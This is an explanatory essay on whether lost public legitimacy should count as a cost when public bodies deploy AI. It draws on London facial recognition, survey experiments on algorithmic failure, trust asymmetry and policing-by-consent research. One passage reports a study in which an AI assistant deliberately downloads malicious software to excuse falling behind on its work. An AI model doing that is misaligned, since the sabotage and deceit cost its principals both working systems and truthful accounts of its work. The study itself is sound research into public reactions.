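# Counting the loss of public legitimacy as a cost in AI deployment decisions

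## What is public legitimacy, and what would it mean to count its loss?

Public legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders have and use it rightfully. Police forces, tax offices and benefits agencies depend on that belief because they need people to report crimes, fill in forms honestly and hand over personal details. When such a body uses an AI system, it is the system's deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it. The deployer can usually work out what the system saves, but it rarely has a figure for how the system affects the deployer's legitimacy. A legitimacy cost is the harm that follows when a decision lowers public legitimacy, including harm to others besides the deployer. People disagree about whether this cost belongs in the same calculation as the savings, and about whether anyone could put a number on it.

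London's police faced a choice of this kind in 2026. Live facial recognition uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. From October 2025 to March 2026, the force tested cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, and one false alert among more than 470,000 people who walked past the cameras. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, but the force gave no comparison with a similar area without cameras, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

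In June the Metropolitan Police announced dozens more static cameras for central London by the end of the year (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). The commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail unless it used technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, 2026, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*). The force gave figures for arrests and crime but none for trust. Trust may have risen in Croydon, since people like to see crime fall. It may also have fallen, or risen among some residents and fallen among others.

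### Legitimacy, trust and consent

The definition above is the descriptive one, so an observer can call a regime legitimate in this sense and still think it immoral. This definition goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, based on long tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. He thought an order based on such faith was more stable than one based on self-interest or habit.

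Normative legitimacy, by contrast, depends on whether the power is in fact rightful, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about what makes power rightful. John Locke based legitimacy on consent, but held that even consent could not legitimate a government that suspended natural law. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging each case for themselves. Power can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A population may be content with a fraud-detection system that quietly singles out one ethnic group, or may reject a fair one because of a false rumour.

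The political theorist David Beetham called the effect of Weber's definition "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that if legitimacy were only belief, a good publicity campaign could manufacture it, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. He proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, people can justify those rules by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled show their consent through their actions. Breaking the rules makes power illegitimate. Rules that no longer match shared beliefs leave a "legitimacy deficit", and people delegitimate power when they stop cooperating or openly disobey.

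Beetham's disagreement with Weber affects how a loss of legitimacy might be counted. He considered it a mistake to ask people whether they believe a power is legitimate, and would look instead at public evidence such as court rulings, the fit between rules and values, and acts of consent or refusal. Under Weber's approach a police force would commission a poll, but under Beetham's it would also want to know how many witnesses had stopped coming forward.

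Writing about AI usually uses the descriptive sense of legitimacy, sometimes attributing it to Beetham. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) credits him with defining legitimacy as widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, which is closer to the view Beetham attacked. This error doesn't affect Abiri's main point, which is that legitimacy is separate from alignment, or whether a system pursues the right objectives safely. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still came to question why a few firms should set the rules of speech. Abiri argues that a system can work well while the people under it dispute anyone's right to run it.

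Several related terms differ in meaning. Trust is willingness to rely on an institution without checking it, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that reliance. Acceptance is the broadest term and includes approval, indifference and resignation. Consent is acceptance that people give expressly, by a vote or an agreement, or show by cooperating. Cooperation is not always evidence of approval, however. A claimant who fills in a benefits form has no other agency to apply to, so filling it in does not show that she approves of the algorithm that processes it. Social licence (or public licence) is a community's informal, continuing approval of an activity, beyond legal permission. People can withdraw it without any change in the law.

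Police facial recognition has some of these but not others. It is lawful, at least for now. In the High Court case *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), two claimants challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The court dismissed the claim in April, finding that concerns about the effect on ethnic minorities did not undermine the policy's lawfulness on the evidence before it. The claimants said they would appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

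Police use of facial recognition is also popular. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in January 2025 and found that 64% supported it and 11% opposed it. Black respondents and those under 35 were significantly more likely to oppose it. Among people who did not trust the police at all, 30% supported it and 39% opposed it. The majority's support may not be firm, since only a quarter of respondents had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use.

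People can be comfortable with a technology without trusting the institution that uses it. In a survey of 1,001 people in January 2026, described in Policing Insight, almost 80% were comfortable with the police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only around 55% trusted the police with it. A single national percentage also doesn't show who dissents. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has pointed out that institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities because they rightly see the social order as unjust.

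### How a cost-benefit analysis works

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up a decision's gains and losses, usually in money, to see whether the total is positive. The analyst begins with a baseline, normally what would happen if nobody acted. She lists how each option would change things from that baseline, for everyone and not only for the body that decides. She then puts a price on each change, using wages for staff time, for instance. Because a pound next year is worth less to people than a pound today, she shrinks later sums by a discount rate and adds up what remains:

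NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and NPV is the net present value. A positive NPV counts in the option's favour.

The UK Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) followed these steps to appraise a proposed law on police facial recognition, rather than any particular set of cameras. It compared the law with doing nothing over ten years, at a discount rate of 3.5%. It calculated that one superintendent and two inspectors in each of 43 force areas would each need about five hours to read 150 pages of guidance, at a total cost of £39,800. A team to set up a new oversight body would cost about £0.5 million. The net present value was minus £0.5 million.

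Officials listed "increased public trust and confidence" among the benefits but gave it no monetary value. They also left extra arrests and saved police time unpriced, since nobody yet knew what the law would contain. More significantly, they listed trust only as a gain. They expected the law to lead to wider use of the cameras and accepted that the extent of use would affect trust, yet their list of unpriced costs does not include lost trust.

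The loss of legitimacy is easy to leave out of deployment decisions because it is spread thinly over many people and is hard to observe. If one in a hundred of the 470,000 people who walked past the Croydon cameras became slightly less willing to ring the police with information, that would be 4,700 people. They might never complain, and the police would have no record of the calls they didn't make.

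Evidence of lost legitimacy also appears late. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, whose legitimacy weakened as its results drifted away from the share of votes cast. People publicly acknowledged the problem only later, and it may have taken the unpopular poll tax to draw their attention to it. Discounting then reduces the value of any loss that does appear. Under the Home Office's rules, a loss of £100 in the tenth and last year counts as about £73, and a loss in the eleventh counts as nothing.

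This cost also often falls on bodies other than the deployer. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Mass expansion of facial recognition will "perpetuate existing biases"* (2025), summarised press coverage of the Home Office's survey work, which reportedly found that minority groups were more likely to avoid areas with live facial recognition, including town centres. If people do stay away, shopkeepers lose custom but the police budget is unaffected. A proper cost-benefit analysis would include the shopkeepers' losses, because it is meant to cover everyone, but a force's own business case would probably leave them out.

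### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AI and public trust tend to mix three claims. The first is that legitimacy matters, so a deployer who ignores the beliefs of the people under its power acts wrongly or at least unwisely. The second is that losing legitimacy is a cost, which a decision-maker may weigh against the gains and large enough gains could outweigh. The third and strongest is that someone can measure this cost.

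Each of these claims can be true without the next. Abiri makes legitimacy an aim of regulation alongside alignment, and his argument does not require assigning it a numerical value. Some hold that legitimacy is a limit on what a deployer may do rather than a cost, so no number of arrests could justify crossing that limit. London's police ethics panel, by contrast, treated distrust as a cost without attaching a unit to it when it asked that the benefits of live facial recognition outweigh any public distrust.

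There is good reason to think that losing legitimacy uses up real resources. Beetham observed that authorities without legitimacy can stay in place by coercion, but that coercion takes a lot of resources and the cooperation they get is poorer. His example is a teacher whose pupils see no value in education and who therefore spends the lesson keeping order. This supports treating lost legitimacy as a cost, but doesn't show how large the cost is. We might know that trust fell, how many people acted on their distrust, or what their actions cost in pounds, and only the last fits straight into the formula. An official who finds no figure may in effect enter a zero. Campaigners tend to make the opposite error and treat evidence that trust matters as proof that it outweighs the gains.

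Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argues that legitimacy matters to people who run public services. In *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector...*, Parker (2025) responds to a thoughtful insider who had asked her whether people cared enough about such complex systems, or could understand them well enough, for public support to matter. He suggested that AI policy was not a priority for most people and that government use of data was unlikely to make them protest. Politicians, meanwhile, feared what a hostile newspaper would do with greater openness.

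Her reply is partly about principle. Public services decide who gets expensive treatment, who goes to prison and which children are taken from their parents, and people cannot choose a different justice system. Her other reasons are practical. After a backlash against a plan to share family doctors' records more widely, three million people opted out. Social workers hesitated to use a predictive tool that flagged families because they did not know what to say when phoning a family if nothing had happened. When students in England protested against the algorithm that graded them during the pandemic, officials shelved other AI projects in education. This last case is a spillover, a loss of trust in one system caused by the conduct of another.

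The opt-outs are the best answer to the doubter, because people can seriously harm a public project by filling in a form at home, without gathering in a crowd. Parker returned to the question of public understanding two months later in *License to build* (2025), a synthesis of her institute's research covering about 16,000 people in four surveys and 400 in deeper studies. Participants judged particular uses of AI rather than AI as a whole, and when asked to choose, they valued an explanation from a human over greater accuracy. If that preference holds outside a survey, a deployer cannot count on better performance to win people over.

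Her later article concludes that successful use of AI in the public sector requires public licence. Her evidence supports the weaker claim that losing this licence can be expensive. The doctors' records case concerned data sharing, not an AI system in operation, and she attaches no sum to any of the three cases. All three are also cases that went wrong, and she does not count the systems that public bodies pushed through despite public unease and that kept working. The London cameras, which the police are extending over the objections of civil liberties groups, may turn out to be one of these.

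## How does an AI deployment wear away consent, and who bears the loss?

Parker's three cases ended with patients filling in opt-out forms, social workers holding back from using a tool, and students protesting. A fall in public legitimacy does harm mainly through actions like these. First, the public notices an event or a slow change in how an institution works. People revise their beliefs about the institution, and some then behave differently. They stop reporting crimes, leave a benefit unclaimed, opt out of a database or vote for a ban. The institution then does its job less well because it relied on what those people used to do.

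*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes how Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents, from whom the state seized millions of dollars. People who read about this may conclude that the agency treats claimants as suspects, and decide not to claim if they later lose their jobs. Unemployment insurance then fails to support people it was created to help.

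An AI deployment can wear away consent slowly, without any scandal. An agency brings in AI to save time, uses it more widely because it works, and lets experienced staff go. Some years later nobody is left who can check the system's decisions or do the work without it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency hide a loss of control that the public notices only later.

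The chain can also break if people never hear of the event or don't believe it. They may also think worse of the agency but carry on as before because they have no alternative, like the benefits claimant in the previous section. Longoni and colleagues point out that claimants usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, but they can choose whether to claim at all. Taxpayers have less room to withdraw, so a tax office's lost legitimacy would more likely appear as careless or dishonest returns.

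The last step, the loss of function, has the least direct evidence. At a workshop on American government, specialists listed signs that trust was close to breaking, which the Federation of American Scientists published in *Broken Trust in Government*. The signs include lower tax compliance, more complaints to Congress and sharp drops in the use of food assistance, for which Walmart's quarterly earnings could be a clue. The participants expected a loop in which distrust drains an agency of skilled staff, services get worse and distrust grows. They were informed people, but they were describing scenarios rather than measured effects. A drop in the use of food assistance could also come from lower unemployment or a change in the rules.

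AI can make the loss of function harder to see. Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, simulated an agency whose scientific reviewers refuse to work because they think politics drives its decisions. The agency fills the gap with AI. In some runs it keeps processing grants while public trust collapses, which Ray calls a "zombie" institution. This happened in about one run in six under a common simplifying assumption about chance, but under the standard assumption every simulated agency ended with an unmanageable backlog. The model also partly builds in the separation between output and trust, because its condition for processing capacity does not include legitimacy. The hazard is still real for a deployer that tracks only throughput, because software may replace the labour or cooperation that people withdraw, and the throughput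 figures will look healthy.

### When one algorithm fails

Longoni and colleagues tested how much a failure changes people's beliefs and where those beliefs spread. They ran 13 preregistered studies, with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection, on 3,724 people. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, attributed either to an algorithm or, in an otherwise identical story, to a person. One story came from a real case in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person) doing this job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

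The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalise a failure from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another. They measure it with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *d* was 0.36 in the Arkansas study, 0.35 in a sample chosen to resemble the US population and 0.34 among people with a background in computing or high technology. Across the main studies it ranged from 0.32 to 0.65. People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalised failures as much as people who scored badly.

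Their explanation is that people see algorithms as more alike than human officials. Social psychologists have long found that people see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, and participants classed algorithms as outsiders. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and of human officials at 4.46. That difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. A further experiment gives stronger support because it changed the belief directly. Some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. They rated the chance of another algorithm failing at 4.64, down from 5.28, which was no longer clearly different from the 4.45 given for a person.

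Human oversight removed the effect too. When participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, they rated its chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. But both remedies depend on the facts. Two agencies that buy the same product share its faults, so a resident has good reason to generalise from one to the other.

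Other researchers have found the same pattern but disagree about its cause. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found that people generalise from AI errors more than from human ones, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from mistakes. If that is right, showing the public that a faulty system had improved would help more than telling them that systems differ.

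Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of error. Their participants read about an assistant, human or AI, that downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In a first experiment with 720 people, the misconduct lowered opinions of chatbot assistants and human assistants as groups, with no significant difference between the two. In a second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged AIs or humans in general. The misconduct lowered opinions of AIs but not of humans. The extra penalty for AI may depend on how broad a group people have in mind. A public that thinks of AI as one very broad group could hold a bad chatbot against a good cancer-screening tool.

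### From beliefs to claims

Longoni and colleagues also asked participants whether they would use a service after reading about the failure, on a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely).

| Service | After a person failed | After an algorithm failed | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 2.63 | 3.15 | 0.27 |
| Cash assistance for families | 2.93 | 3.97 | 0.55 |
| Consumer complaints | 3.56 | 4.36 | 0.52 |

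The largest effect came in a smaller supplementary study of 200 people. Participants read that an algorithm, or a person, working on child abuse for a Pennsylvania police department had failed. They then rated their trust in the Rhode Island police, who had done nothing wrong in the story but used an algorithm or a person for similar work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 in the algorithm version and 4.02 in the person version (*d* = 1.13).

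These figures are weaker evidence of spillover than they look. Everyone in the studies read about a failure, so the studies can't show how willing people would have been to apply without one. The people who read about an algorithm were also deciding whether to apply to an algorithm, and some may prefer to deal with a person. In the researchers' own breakdown, the expectation that the second system would also fail explained only about a quarter of the gap for disability benefits, consumer complaints and trust in the police, and about three-tenths for family assistance. A general dislike of automated decisions is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

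They also measured whether people intended to apply, not whether they did. Even after reading about the algorithm, the average participant leaned towards applying for disability benefits, and many participants did not need the money. Parents in hardship might apply whatever they thought of the software. Others might already find the form humiliating, and a small extra doubt could be enough to stop them.

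### Efficiency alone, and efficiency with its risks

Wuttke and colleagues asked what people think of government AI when it works, and what they think once they learn how much control they lose to it. They treated its use as a case of delegation, in which a principal (ultimately the public) hands a task to an agent it can't fully supervise. The three dangers they identified are that the public may be unable to see how the system decides, to challenge its decisions, or to go back to doing without it.

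Their 2025 survey experiment in the United Kingdom covered 1,198 people from an online panel. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. For each topic, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. One described human officials doing the work, with delays and mistakes. Another described AI doing it faster, more cheaply or more consistently. The other three repeated those benefits and each added one of the dangers. In the tax version about dependency, for example, the government had laid off so many auditors that nobody could find the cause when the AI made systematic errors.

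After each description, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their feeling that the country was losing control over important decisions. The first row of the table gives the average ratings for human officials, and the other rows give the change from those averages.

| What participants read | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
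| AI, with benefits only | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| AI, with benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to challenge | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| AI, with benefits but opaque | −0.55 | +1.29 |

The second row matters most for counting legitimacy. People who read only about efficiency trusted government more but also felt they had less control over it. A deployer that polled only on trust after a smooth launch would record a gain and miss the loss of perceived control. People who read about a danger as well as the same benefits trusted government less than those who read about human officials. Among those who read about dependency, 81.6% scored above the midpoint for lost control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. In the three risk groups, between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the government to use less AI, an opinion that can lead to support for bans.

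The effect on trust was less clear in the welfare case, where only the fall for the opaque system was statistically significant. Welfare also had the lowest trust under human officials, at 2.97, and its description mentioned waits of four to six weeks. Perhaps people are more forgiving of a system that replaces a bad one.

Wuttke and colleagues describe their results as the effect of making people aware of risks that come with delegation, but participants were also reacting to descriptions of systems that had already gone wrong. The tax description about challenging decisions ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and others report errors. The opening comparison instead favours AI, since it sets a slow, fallible human service beside a quick AI one with no faults. Some of the 0.51 gain may reflect how people would respond to any government that paid refunds sooner.

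The experiment also qualifies the finding that human oversight removes transference. In the version about challenging tax assessments, a human auditor officially signs every assessment but has no time to read most of them. Across versions of this kind, trust fell by 0.45 overall. Oversight seems to protect trust as long as people believe the overseer has real power to change the decision.

### Do these changes last?

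None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether the feeling of lost control lasts. Participants read a few paragraphs and answered immediately, with no competing news. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were hypothetical, that their panel was not a probability sample, and that reactions may change as the technology becomes familiar. The feeling might fade after a year of quick tax refunds, or a single wrong bill might bring it back.

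Research on existing attitudes gives some reason to expect that information alone has little lasting effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes work in which general information about ethical AI barely changed citizens' trust or support for policy. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government or in AI predicted their views better. General reassurance is less vivid than a story about ruined claimants, so the two sets of findings can both be right. But if prior attitudes dominate, many of the people who rated the Rhode Island police lower would probably have returned to their earlier opinion within weeks.

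In the 1980s Richard Eiser and colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 km away and to new ones. But the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well, as Eiser and White (2006) report in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. If the worst accident in the industry's history changed opinion only modestly, a news story about a benefits algorithm is unlikely to transform opinion of government AI. However, nuclear power was already a familiar subject of dispute, while many people have no settled view of government AI, so their opinions may shift more easily.

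### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

If trust falls quickly and recovers slowly, a deployer can't offset one bad incident with one good one. The psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case for this asymmetry in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), where he argued that institutions build trust slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. He blamed conflicts over managing risk on the way participatory democracy works, amplified by technological and social change, and not on public ignorance. He and his colleagues had given people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some favourable, such as that the plant kept good records, and some unfavourable, such as that it had falsified them. Eiser and White later reanalysed the data and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the unfavourable statements lowered trust by 4.73 on average and the favourable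 ones raised it by 3.07.

Slovic's explanation is partly that bad events are more visible than good ones. An accident or a lie is a definite event, but it is hard to say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. The same is true of an algorithm that calculates a million benefits correctly.

Later studies found the same pattern in some settings but not in others. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, and again bad events affected trust more than good ones. But nuclear power and modified food both already had many opponents, who may have believed the news that fitted their views. Eiser and White described an experiment that tested this by attaching the same twelve events to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less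 negatively. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, while good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals.

Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, both found that people's response to news depended on their initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. An average change in trust can therefore be misleading for AI in public services. The same wrongful stop after a facial recognition match might barely trouble people who trust the police but confirm the suspicions of people who don't.

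The effect of good news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy, such as careful selection and training of staff. In Eiser and White's new experiment on nuclear plants, which used a scale from −3 to +3, a good policy raised trust by 1.69 points and a bad one lowered it by 1.68, while a good event raised it by only 0.83. A deployer would therefore do better to announce a binding rule, such as a right of appeal to a person, than to publicise one criminal caught by its cameras.

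*Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that people's trust in an AI model responds more to surprising results than to bad results as such. Participants learned over repeated trials how far to believe an AI that stated its confidence. Their learning rate, which sets how far people revise their trust after each result, depended on how confident the AI was. With an overconfident AI, the rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, so trust fell faster than it rose. With an underconfident AI, the pattern reversed, with rates of 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. These participants saw every result, which citizens seldom do, and they were judging a tool rather than an institution. Still, a police force that promises near-perfect accuracy will probably lose trust after errors faster than it gains trust after successes.

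### Who bears the loss

Even a deployer that foresaw all this might go ahead, because much of the loss falls on other people. Suppose a system brings its deployer a gain of 5 and causes a loss of trust worth 10 in the same unit. The deployer bears only 2 of that loss, perhaps through complaints and lawsuits, while agencies and citizens elsewhere bear the other 8. The deployer sees a net gain of 3 and proceeds, although the deployment leaves everyone, taken together, worse off by 5.

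In general, if a deployer gains *G* and bears a share *s* of the total loss *L*, it will proceed whenever *G* is greater than *sL*. The deployment has a net benefit only when *G* is greater than *L*. With a loss of 10 and a share of one-fifth, any gain between 2 and 10 leads to a deployment that does more harm than good. A careful, honest deployer can estimate every figure in its own budget correctly and still make the wrong decision for the public.

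The problem gets worse when several agencies face the same choice. Suppose each of five agencies can gain 5 by deploying a system that damages trust by 10, and the damage is spread evenly, so that each agency loses 2 from every deployment. If all five deploy, each gains 5 and loses 10, for a net loss of 5. An agency that holds back while the other four deploy loses 8. Each agency therefore does better by deploying, whatever the others do, but all five would be better off if none did. Economists call this a commons problem, and the shared resource here is public trust in government AI.

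The evidence on spillover suggests who, besides the deployer, might bear the loss. The first group is other agencies, such as the Rhode Island police, who were not at fault. Politicians and local councils may also lose trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that trust transfers between administrative processes, local government, political leaders and the AI systems that government uses. A developer with a better product may lose a sale. Some of the loss also falls on people who give up something they were entitled to, such as a parent who doesn't claim benefits. A benefits agency that frightens off eligible families pays out less, so its accounts record their loss as a saving.

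No experiment has measured *s*, and the figures of 10 and 2 are only illustrations. The share depends on the deployer. A national government that runs tax, welfare and policing bears more of the damage than a single town's police force, so it has more reason to take that damage into account. Adding up the losses also assumes that each scandal does as much harm as the last, but a public that already expects the worst may lose little more trust.

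The same problem applies to gains in trust. If Wuttke and colleagues are right that a visibly useful system raises trust in government as a whole, the deployer receives only part of that benefit. For example, a careful system with human review and proper appeals might cost its deployer 3 more than it saves but add 10 to public trust, of which 2 comes back to the deployer. The deployer would be 1 worse off and would reject the system, although everyone together would gain 7.

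## What does policing by consent show about trust and cooperation?

Policing is a good place to test whether people who lose trust in an institution also stop helping it. Officers witness few crimes and rely on the public to report the rest. Emergency call centres log the time and place of each report, so researchers can check whether calls fall after a scandal. Under the British doctrine of policing by consent, police power comes from public approval.

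### The nine principles

Officials usually present the doctrine as nine principles and credit them to Robert Peel, the Home Secretary who founded the Metropolitan Police in 1829. The Home Office's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012) lists them. Under these principles, the police can do their job only if the public approves of their existence, actions and behaviour. Approval brings willing cooperation, and the more people cooperate, the less force officers need. Officers should earn approval by serving the law impartially, not by pandering to public opinion. Under the last principle, the test of a good force is the absence of crime, not visible police action. By that test, the fall in crime around the Croydon cameras would matter if the cameras caused it, but the count of 173 arrests would not.

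The Home Office explained that police power comes from the common consent of the public, and that no individual can withdraw consent from the police or from a law. Individuals can still withdraw cooperation, for example by not calling the police or by refusing to give a statement, and researchers have tried to count these withdrawals.

The Home Office also admitted that it had no evidence linking the list to Peel. It thought that the first two commissioners, Charles Rowan and Richard Mayne, had probably devised the principles, and that every new officer had received them in the force's instructions from 1829. *The 'Peelian Principles'* (Andrews, 2025) shows that even this account is doubtful. Historians now generally agree that the police historian Charles Reith put the list into its present form in 1952. Rowan's 1829 instructions contain a few of the ideas but not the nine principles. They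 call the absence of crime the best proof of efficiency, and they advise constables to keep their temper so that bystanders will help them. Even so, *Peelian principles renewed* (Kirchmaier and O'Connell, 2026), a paper on policing and AI, still credits Peel.

The principles are Reith's explanation, written long after Peel founded the force, of why he thought the police had succeeded. That explanation still needs to be tested. If Peel had built the force on the principles, two centuries of British policing might count as a test of the theory.

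The early police seem to have had little public consent. In 1830 a mob killed Constable Joseph Grantham as he tried to break up a fight, and a coroner's jury called it justifiable homicide. Police can also keep working after losing public approval. When a serving officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, trust in the police fell sharply, especially among women, and the scandal contributed to the Metropolitan Police commissioner's resignation, but the force kept operating. Andrews also cites the historian Clive Emsley, who noted studies that found similar levels of cooperation with the police in states that outsiders regard as dictatorial. People may cooperate because they approve of the police, but also because they are afraid or have nobody else to call.

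### Tyler's chain from fairness to cooperation

The American psychologist Tom Tyler turned a similar idea into a testable theory. It starts from procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, apart from the outcome. Officers show it when they let people give their side, apply rules neutrally, treat people with respect and act from motives people can trust. In Tyler's model, people treated this way come to see the police as legitimate. They then obey the law and help the police because they think they should, even when they run little risk of punishment. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) argued that perceived legitimacy affects compliance and cooperation at least as much as fear of punishment does.

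If the model is right, an AI system that makes decisions feel arbitrary would reduce people's cooperation with its deployer, even if the decisions were more accurate than before.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that people who say the police are fair also tend to call them legitimate and to report obeying the law. But they see little evidence that perceived fairness causes legitimacy, or that legitimacy causes compliance. The influence could run the other way. Someone who already regards the police as legitimate may judge the same traffic stop more kindly, and someone who obeys the law may have had only pleasant encounters with the police. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, calls this the problem of reverse causality.

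Nagin and Telep mainly object that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, community and family, so a few courteous encounters are unlikely to change them much. They insist that they are not merely asking for randomised trials. They also doubt that courtesy reduces theft or assault, since people think those acts are wrong whatever they think of the police. They still favour fair treatment for its own sake.

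Experiments with hypothetical scenarios tend to support Tyler. In *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, people who considered an officer behaving fairly rated their trust in the police at an average of 3.70, against 3.01 for those who considered one behaving unfairly. Their ratings of police legitimacy were 3.28 and 2.80, respectively. Like the studies of failed algorithms, this experiment measured immediate reactions to a story.

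In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) tested the theory in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They chose 40 high-crime streets in each city and randomly assigned half of them to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice. Other officers, with half a day's training in patrol tactics, covered the remaining streets. Observers who didn't know which officers had received the longer training rode along on 129 shifts.

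The training made officers fairer and less often disrespectful. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than on the comparison streets during the nine months of the trial. Residents of the comparison streets became more likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

Yet residents' views of police legitimacy hardly changed. On the streets with trained officers, residents rated the legitimacy of the city's police about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than residents of the other streets did, and that of the police on their own street about a tenth lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their findings did not support Tyler's model. Crime fell without a measurable rise in legitimacy, so the improvement probably came about in some other way.

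This was a good but limited test. Trained officers supplied only between 49% and 61% of the police time on their streets, so residents kept meeting untrained ones. The trial could reliably detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

A systematic review of 28 studies of police training, summarised in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, is less discouraging. The odds of compliance and cooperation were 1.62 times as high among people who dealt with trained officers. The odds ratio for legitimacy was 1.58, but it rested on only seven evaluations and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.148), so the review neither establishes nor rules out an effect on legitimacy. In *The limits of procedural justice*, Thacher finds the association between fairness and legitimacy convincing after three decades of research, but sees little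 evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve cooperation.

These trials mostly concern how to gain legitimacy. A deployer worried about losing it needs to know whether people who turn against the police stop helping them. Researchers can't randomly assign scandals to cities, so they have studied what happened to emergency calls when a scandal broke.

### The missing calls in Milwaukee

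In October 2004 several off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude, after accusing him of stealing a police badge. The public learned of it on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* ran the story on its front page with a photograph of Jude's swollen face. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) compared calls about crime to 911, the American emergency number, before and after the story ran. The researchers counted weekly calls from March 2004 to December 2005 in 596 neighbourhoods of roughly 1,000 people each.

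Their method, an interrupted time series, uses the trend before an event to estimate what would have happened without it. In simplified form, the model was:

log(expected calls) = a + b·t + c·After + d·s + e·s² + controls

In this equation, t is the week, After is 0 before the story and 1 afterwards, and s is the number of weeks since the story. The term c allows calls to jump or drop immediately after the story, while d and e describe a curve that can fall and then recover. The model also controlled for recorded crime, the month and fixed differences between neighbourhoods.

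Desmond and colleagues estimated that Milwaukee lost about 22,200 calls and that the effect lasted for over a year. The American Sociological Association's *Police Violence Against Unarmed Black Men Results in Loss of Thousands* (2016) compares this with about 110,000 crime-related calls in the same period. If that figure counts only calls actually made, about one expected call in six was missing. Black neighbourhoods made up 31% of the city's neighbourhoods but accounted for 56% of the loss. Calls from Milwaukee's Black neighbourhoods also fell after police in New York killed Sean Bell in 2006, an apparent spillover from one police force to another.

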